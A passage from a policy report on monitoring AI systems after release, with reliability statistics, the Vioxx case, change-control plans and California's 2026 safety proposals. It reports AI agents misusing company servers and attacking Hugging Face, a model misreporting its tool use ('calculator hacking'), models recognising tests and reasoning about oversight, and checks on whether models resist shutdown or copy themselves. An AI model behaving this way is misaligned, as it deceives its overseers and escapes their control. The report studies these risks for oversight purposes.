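Protecting developers who report promptly, as US aviation protects pilots, would address that worry. A 2005 federal law protects hospitals in a different way. It generally stops plaintiffs from using the reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, but leaves the original medical records available. A similar rule for AI would let a developer write a frank report without giving plaintiffs evidence to use against it, and a family like the Raines could still obtain the chat logs. The protection should not cover false reports or known dangers that a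 company chose to ignore. Otherwise, a developer could escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting promptly.

Independent access is the only one of these remedies that could also show whether a company is looking properly for incidents. An auditor who can see which alerts a company receives and how staff respond could discover that nobody reads them. An auditor with a legal right of access could also have asked questions that METR could not, such as why OpenAI's tests continued after the alert of 27 June. The audits that Illinois will require do not directly cover incident reporting.

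## Can monitoring find a hazard that has not yet caused harm?

A latent hazard is one that has not yet caused an event anyone noticed, so even a developer with every reason to look for incidents can miss it. Whether an incident report could ever reveal the hazard depends largely on why it is hidden.

Sometimes a system has a dangerous capability that nobody has misused yet, like the assistant whose stored notes led it to explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily. If a researcher hadn't discovered this, there would have been nothing to report until someone used the answer, and the lack of reports would have shown only that nobody had used it yet.

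Other hazards are tendencies that appear only in rare conditions. For example, the pharmacy assistant might approve any order that a customer calls urgent. Even after a customer did so, the first report would describe one odd order, which the pharmacy chain might attribute to chance.

A hazard can also already be causing harm that goes unnoticed because similar events are common. Suppose the assistant's shorter answers lead a few more customers each month to take a painkiller that is dangerous with their blood thinner. Hospitals often treat internal bleeding, and a doctor has no particular reason to ask whether the patient consulted a chatbot. Hundreds of people could be harmed this way without anyone filing a report.

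### How much does a clean record prove?

A developer may point out that its assistant has handled a million sessions without harming anyone. If each session has the same small chance $p$ of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of no harm in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

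If a million sessions pass without harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3 in a million sessions. An assistant with a million sessions a day could therefore still be harming three people a day. To lower the bound to one in 100 million, the developer would need 300 million sessions without harm, which would take 300 days at that rate.

This calculation holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o about every ten weeks. At a million sessions a day, ten weeks would bring the bound down to about 1 in 23 million, but the count would have to restart with the next update. Restarting may be too strict if the update changes very little, but the developer would need other evidence of that. An assistant whose memory changes with every session may never stay the same long enough.

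A model's behaviour can vary a lot before it is replaced. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. At the median, rates varied more during the life of one model than they changed from one model to the next. Some of the variation may come from changes made after release, such as edits to the standing instructions.

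The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every harm. Suppose the true rate is one in 100 million, so that a million sessions a day cause one harm every 100 days on average. In the review of drug side effects described earlier, the median study implied that people reported only 6 per cent of them. At that rate, the average wait for the first report would be

$$\frac{100}{0.06} \approx 1{,}670 \text{ days},$$

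or more than four and a half years.

| Share of harms reported | Average wait for the first report | Wait for a 95% chance of a report | Average number of harms by the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 days | 300 days | 1 |
| 50% | 200 days | 600 days | 2 |
| 6% | 1,670 days | 5,000 days | 17 |

The reporting rate for AI could be much higher or lower than in medicine. But a developer that updates its system every ten weeks would release more than 20 updates in 1,670 days, so the first report might describe a fault that had long since disappeared or become much worse.

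### Catastrophes without smaller warnings

Incident reporting works best when small accidents come before large ones. This is likely when the same fault can cause both minor and severe harm. An assistant that gives wrong medication doses will probably make many people mildly ill before it kills anyone, because most wrong doses are not fatal.

Some catastrophes need several conditions to coincide, and nothing visible happens until they do. For the pathogen assistant to contribute to an outbreak, its user must want to cause one, have a suitable laboratory and have an account with the right notes. Thousands of curious people without a laboratory could receive the same answer and have no reason to report it. An incomplete protocol doesn't cause a smaller outbreak that would serve as a warning, so the outbreak could be the first event anyone noticed.

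A fault can also affect many copies of a model at once. Suppose a coding agent deletes files whenever it gets a certain error message. If an update to a popular software package makes that message common, thousands of copies of the agent could delete files on the same afternoon, even though none had done so before.

Some serious events give warning. OpenAI's agents had been misusing its servers for about nine weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. But nobody can count on such signs. Bommasani and colleagues argue that, besides observed harms, the evidence for AI policy should include modelling, simulations and adversarial testing. If a catastrophe has no smaller warnings, these methods may provide the only evidence available in time.

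### Vioxx and hidden heart attacks

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) shows how long harm can go unnoticed among common events. US regulators approved it on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million people had taken it.

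David Graham, a drug safety official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A study he led, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), found that the odds of serious heart disease were 59 per cent higher for people taking Vioxx than for those taking celecoxib, a similar drug.

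*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger estimate, suggesting that Vioxx may have caused 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide. That matches 80 million users multiplied by the trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. It is probably too high, because many users took the drug only briefly, and in the study's own British data the risk rose clearly only after three months of continuous use.

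Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so doctors had little reason to blame the painkiller Vioxx. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. Reports of heart attacks linked to Vioxx crossed the statistical threshold for a warning only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. The database eventually held 2,422 of these reports, and 93 per cent of the heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal. People reported most of them only after publicity had made the danger known.

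Voluntary reports may have been slightly more useful than this suggests. Patadia and colleagues do not list plain "myocardial infarction", the medical name for a heart attack, among their search terms, so they may have missed some early reports. The FDA had also prepared two reports on possible heart problems in February 2001. In June 2000, it had received the results of a trial in which 0.5 per cent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent on another painkiller, naproxen. This warning came years before Vioxx was withdrawn, but people misread it at first because they supposed that naproxen protected the heart.

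Health records could have revealed the danger much sooner than voluntary reports did. Patadia and colleagues found that European records covering more than 30 million people showed a strong association by the third quarter of 2000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found that one method would have detected an association within two years of the drug's British launch, and another within three years.

Both studies had the advantage of hindsight, because the researchers already knew which drug and harm to look for. A search across every drug and illness would also have produced false alarms. Patadia and colleagues add that getting access to the records could have taken up to a year, and that their method did not adjust for other differences between people who took Vioxx and those who did not.

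Similar research on AI would be harder because usually no record connects use with harm. A developer knows who used its assistant, and a hospital knows who had internal bleeding, but neither normally has the other's data. The pharmacy chain is better placed than most companies. It could check whether pharmacists correct orders from the assistant more often than phone orders. A developer could also give an update to half its users at first and compare the two groups.

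Vioxx also stayed essentially the same while it was on sale, so researchers could combine several years of records. An AI assistant may change many times in that period, leaving much less data on each version.

### Testing the system people actually use

Active monitoring means looking for a hazard without waiting for a report. The most direct method is to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities on the live configuration, which is the system with its current instructions, memory and tools. In the pathogen example, a tester would get a refusal in a new chat but could get the dangerous answer when using copies of notes from real accounts.

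Testers also need far fewer attempts than a company that waits for incidents, because they can create the rare condition themselves. Suppose only one session in 100 million includes a dangerous question about the pathogen, and one account in 1,000 has notes that would make the assistant answer it. A tester who asks the question on copies of 3,000 randomly chosen accounts has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such account. The tester still has to think of the question. Testers who never call an order urgent, for example, won't find an assistant that approves urgent orders.

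An agent that can delete files or send messages could do real damage during a test, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used coding agents. They gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only access to some services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

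Outsiders can test live models too. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must generally give independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market and to that model's written reasoning, if available. Evaluators can also test the version with the fewest safeguards, which helps show what a user could obtain by bypassing the safeguards. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

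With this access, an outside evaluator would probably find a dangerous capability in the model itself more easily than one that depends on an integrator's setup. The Code's safety chapter applies to models, so it doesn't entitle the evaluator to access the pharmacy chain's stored notes or ordering tool.

### Sampling conversations and counting users in distress

Reviewers can also read a random sample of real conversations, without having to guess what triggers a fault. If the share of dosage answers that advise seeing a pharmacist falls from 90 to 40 per cent, 100 answers from each month would be enough to show it. But to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million conversations, they would need to read 3 million.

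Software can read that many messages, but false alarms are a problem. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 contains a dangerous answer, and an automated grader catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 90 dangerous answers and about 1,000 harmless ones, so people would still have to check the flagged messages.

Samples also let a developer estimate how many of its users are at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gives initial estimates for users active in a given week:

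- 0.07 per cent show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania;
- 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent;
- 0.15 per cent show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that April. For a group that size, 0.15 per cent would be 750,000 people, and 0.07 per cent would be 350,000. The categories overlap, so adding these figures would count some people twice. Even so, the estimates indicate the scale of possible risk, which a handful of lawsuits could not do.

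OpenAI's figures do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, so researchers would need a comparison group, as they did for Vioxx. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures because the conversations it counts are so rare, and that future estimates may not be comparable with these. Clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

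OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 reduced answers that fell short of its standards for conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65 per cent. It does not say how common such answers were in ordinary use before or after the update, so outsiders cannot work out how many users still received one. OpenAI published the estimate two months after the Raine family sued, and only then announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

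### Predicting behaviour from real conversations

Williams and colleagues used past conversations to predict how a new model would behave after release. They took conversations with an older model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about the use of tools. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

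OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, its method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. Where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92 per cent of the time and the usual tests were right 54 per cent of the time. The method's median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction might be 15 or about 7.

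The results were weaker for GPT-5.4, the only model for which the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcomes. In 11 of 20 categories, the method did better than assuming nothing would change, but on average it was no better. It did better in categories that changed substantially, beating that assumption in 8 of 11. Developers most need predictions for these categories, but they can't know in advance which ones they will be.

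The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. The method would still have exposed the behaviour before it first reached users in an earlier model, GPT-5.1.

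Some hazards are too rare for this approach. OpenAI says the approach can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The main study also excluded business and API conversations, so it would not have covered the pharmacy chain's app.

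Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough check on a developer's claims, at least for ordinary chat.

### When models recognise a test

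A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every type of conventional test, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records as tests. These records often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and 5.1 per cent of simulations built from real conversations.

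A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while working, so the researchers also looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight, in the model's written reasoning. They found it in 62 to 76 per cent of runs in two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, but in only 0.12 per cent of real conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

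Whether a model recognises a test matters more when the test finds nothing. If a model writes a dangerous protocol during a test, it has that capability, whether or not it recognised the test. If it refuses, the tester can't be sure that it would also refuse a customer. Repeating an obvious test every month would not remove that doubt. Tests built from real conversations should help, but graders often need to read the model's reasoning to detect deception. If future models reason less openly, both deception and awareness of tests will be harder to detect.

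### Is active monitoring a form of assessment?

Active monitoring is best at finding dangerous capabilities that testers already know to look for, as long as they test the live configuration. Sampling can find common changes in a system's answers, but linking those changes to harm usually requires other records, such as hospital data. Rare tendencies with unknown triggers are the hardest to find, because testers may never create the right conditions and a sample may be too small to include an example.

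Much of this work is assessment, even when it is called monitoring. A developer that tests July's assistant for dangerous capabilities has to choose the questions, reproduce the setup and judge the results, just as it would before a release. Testing after release lets it use real notes and recent conversations, but users may already be exposed to the hazard. Counting users in distress or comparing hospital records is more clearly monitoring, because it requires people to have used the system.

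The AI Act's definition of monitoring requires reviewing experience from use. A capability test on a private copy of an assistant may not count, although Article 72 also refers to data from "other sources". If regulators read the duty narrowly, a provider could comply by studying complaints and logs without testing for a capability that nobody had yet misused.

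## How can checks before release be combined with checks after it?

Testing a live system involves much the same work as testing one before release. People disagree about how much a developer should have to show before release and what can wait until afterwards. Much of the recent debate has taken place in California, where lawmakers have tried to answer the question several times since 2024.

### The case for learning from use

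Bommasani and colleagues based their 2025 report for California on the principle of "trust but verify", under which companies design their own safety practices and outsiders check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend this approach as an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a bad policy and a late one may leave people exposed to serious risks. They hope California's SB 53 will produce the evidence for better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an alternative to both requiring approval in advance and relying only on legal liability after harm.

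An agency that approves models in advance has to decide what to test before it has seen how people use them. If it guesses wrong, it may delay a safe product or approve a dangerous one. Some companies also object to the cost. In 2023 IBM argued that licensing would hold back smaller companies and open-source developers and strengthen the largest firms. If a licence cost $5 million, for example, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half.

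People on this side concede a good deal. Bommasani and colleagues accept that powerful AI could cause "potentially irreversible harms", though they note that experts disagree about how likely these are. Singer, Bateman and colleagues say more should follow SB 53, and that many governments will want to know a model has passed suitable safety tests before they allow it to be deployed. IBM accepted rules for risky uses of AI and legal liability for the companies responsible.

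Parts of the industry have since moved towards testing models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the one American brokerage firms use to regulate themselves.

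### The case for a check first

SB 1047, a bill Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down before training began, and an outside audit every year. No state agency would have had to approve the model. The developer would have judged the risk before release, and the Attorney General could have sued if the developer broke the law.

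Supporters say the incidents of 2026 proved them right. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, told Mission Local that in national security, governments plan for an attack before it happens. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thinks California could already have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to do more to prevent losses of control.

It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Its ban on risky releases would not have helped, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. The duties that began before training were more relevant, but the yearly audits were not due to start until 2026, so the first auditor might not have finished by July.

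Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that Newsom objected mainly because the bill covered every large model regardless of its risk, instead of risky models of all sizes. He also wanted regulation based on empirical evidence, and asked experts for the report that Bommasani and colleagues wrote. In *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) compare this to the tobacco industry's use of research to delay regulation. They also criticise the report for saying almost nothing about liability.

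Eight members of Congress from California had opposed the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the attack that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wants a federal institute to do the regulating.

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Tutt argued that criminal law and injury lawsuits would not be enough to regulate complex algorithms. He proposed a federal agency, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, that could review the most dangerous algorithms for approval before sale and use lighter measures, such as standards and disclosure, for the rest.

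Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They found that simply copying drug approval would suit the most advanced AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define. The pharmacy assistant, for example, was a different product by June.

Supporters of checks before release also recognise their limits. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has called for slower development but not a complete pause, and points out that anyone can already download countless open models. Still, supporters have the better argument where harm is irreversible, because it may take a catastrophe to show that a developer should have waited.

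### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a way to combine approval with later changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. That would be slow for AI software that its maker retrains every few months. Since December 2022, federal law has expressly allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. It works as follows:

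1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner.
2. It sets out how it will make and test each change, including the data it will use, the score the new version must reach and how it will inform users.
3. It assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, separately and together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
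5. Later, the manufacturer makes a planned change and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without asking again.
6. If the company wants to make a different change or depart from the test plan, it generally needs a new submission.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is one device with such a plan. The software tells people without specialist training how to move the probe to take ultrasound images of the heart. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and almost 99 per cent of the scans were good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

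For this type of device, the FDA requires a protocol that states how large a change can be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and that gives the tests and pass marks for changes within that limit. This is practical because the software has one narrow job, and a heart specialist can judge whether an image is usable. The FDA still depends on the company to run the later tests honestly.

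### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. After a "substantial modification", a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, which is the Act's main check before release. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider set out at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The technical documentation must describe those changes and explain how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements. A recruitment system could therefore retrain on new applications every month without a new assessment if its provider had set this out at the first one.

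The European version involves less outside scrutiny. For most of the Act's listed sensitive uses, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a company can approve its own plan for future changes. Article 43(4) also doesn't say how specific the plan must be, and a plan like "We will retrain the system to improve its accuracy" could describe almost any change.

Even an unplanned change counts as substantial only if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, and the provider is also the first to judge whether it does. The main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how strictly authorities will interpret these rules.

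### Would a change plan suit a general assistant?

A developer can plan new versions of a general assistant but cannot list in advance everything that users will store in its memory or that integrators will connect to it. In the pharmacy case, the developer could have put the March update in a plan, but not the ordering tool, which the pharmacy chain chose to connect, or the note about two tablets a day, which nobody planned.

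An alternative to listing changes is to set limits on behaviour. The pharmacy chain could promise that the assistant will always confirm a dose before it places an order, whatever has changed since the last test. This seems feasible for an app with a few well-understood dangers. But a general assistant also answers questions about chemistry, debt and divorce, so its developer would need a very long list of limits and would still miss any failure it had not thought of.

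The plan would also have to specify which version to compare each update with. Suppose 90 per cent of the assistant's dosage answers advise seeing a pharmacist, and each update may lower this by no more than two percentage points from the previous version. After ten updates, the figure could be 70 per cent even though every update followed the rule. If the developer instead compares every update with the January version, the same two-point limit keeps the figure at 88 per cent or above.

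Testing each change separately is also not enough. In the replay of the pharmacy case, the new model and the stored note caused most of their harm in combination. Each change alone would have passed a limit of 5 harmful orders per 1,000, so only a test of both together would have caught the problem.

A change plan therefore fits the pharmacy chain's app better than the general model underneath it. The chain could write a plan for its own product and rerun the tests whenever the developer updates the model. It would need notice of each update and enough time to test the new version before the developer withdrew the old one.

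### Releasing in stages

Developers can also limit the damage from an untested change by giving it to a few users first. For the pharmacy assistant, a staged release might work like this:

1. The chain gives the new version to 1 per cent of its customers and keeps the old version for everyone else.
2. Before starting, it decides what would make it stop, such as pharmacists having to correct more than 5 in every 1,000 orders.
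3. It names someone who can stop the release without asking the sales team.
4. After two weeks, it compares the two groups. If the new version has stayed within the limits, it goes to 10 per cent of customers, and later to everyone.

The company should choose the stopping conditions early because stopping is harder once a release is under way and customers like it. The same applies to tests inside a company. When OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's servers in June, the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. A rule that any such takeover ends the run would have left less to the team's judgement.

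A condition also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its small user trial because the users liked it.

A small first stage says little about rare harms. Suppose an assistant has a million sessions a day and 1 per cent of them use the new version. After a week without any harm, the developer has 70,000 sessions of evidence. By the same calculation as for a clean record, the rate of harm could still be as high as

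$$\frac{3}{70{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{23{,}000}.$$

At full scale, that would be about 43 harms a day. A fault that develops as the assistant's memory fills up might not appear during the first week.

Releasing a model in stages gives less protection when the developer releases its weights. OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes between February and November 2019, and watched for misuse before releasing each larger one. If it had found serious misuse, it could have held back the next size, but people would have kept the copies they already had.

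### When the follow-up study comes late

Medicine also has a system for releasing a product before all the evidence is in. Since 1992 the FDA has used *accelerated approval* for some drugs that treat serious illnesses. A company can start selling a drug based on an early sign that it is likely to work, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they don't.

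The follow-up trials often run late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined 278 accelerated approvals. The required trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

Even a finished trial may not lead to quick action. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023. Congress has made withdrawal faster and allowed the FDA to require that a follow-up trial be under way before it approves a drug.

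Delay would be worse for AI, because a study that takes a year may describe a version that is no longer in use. A regulator could make permission to sell the product expire unless the developer finishes the study by a set date, but it may hesitate to withdraw something that millions of people use every day. It would be easier to make expansion depend on the study, so that the product keeps its present users but cannot add users or tools until the developer has produced the results.

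### What California proposed in November 2026

California's latest proposals would combine checks before and after release for the largest developers. They come from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The report again proposes outside audits and emergency shutdown, two of the main requirements in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

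Under California's proposals, the state would set basic safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California). Licensed private auditors would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Because testing would continue after release, an auditor could examine an update or a new memory feature without waiting for an incident. Governor Newsom has already signed two laws that would help, SB 813 on independent verification and AB 1405 on a register of auditors.

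The state could also order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and then investigate what had happened.

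The developer would have first responsibility for containing a problem. Khaberni, a Jordanian news site, reports that companies would need to work with cloud providers on ways to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would regularly check these measures, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

Under other proposals, companies that use AI to build more powerful AI would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to this, and the state could cap it. Another of the report's proposals would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, filling one of the gaps in SB 53.

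### Objections to the proposals

Auditors may be reluctant to criticise companies that can stop working with them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters. The November report suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies, and proposes letting the state revoke the licence of an auditor that is not independent enough.

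Auditors also need enough access to do their work. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. California could set them by law.

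The shutdown power is narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. Khaberni says that, according to the report itself, models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Officials would also need evidence of imminent danger to use the power, and a latent hazard may not provide it. In the pathogen example, the researcher's transcript would prove that the assistant could give a dangerous answer, but not that anyone was about to use that answer. Officials might have to wait, unless the state's standards separately required the developer to fix the fault.

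Although the proposals cover only catastrophic risks, the report argues that auditors who can test for these risks will make it easier to test for other harms later. The evidence dilemma applies here too, since standards the state writes in 2027 may suit that year's models better than later ones. But a state that can revise its standards every year is less likely to entrench a mistake than one that puts detailed tests in a statute.

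### Where the proposals stand

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December he said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue an executive order the following week so agencies could start preparing (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026).

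The legislature is unlikely to act that quickly. Chris Micheli, an expert on California's legislature, told KALW that lawmakers will meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Governor-elect Becerra takes office that day. He has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to put independent verification and shutdown authority into law.

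Anthropic has welcomed the report's direction. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who spoke for the company, is now its chief global affairs officer and co-led the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify".
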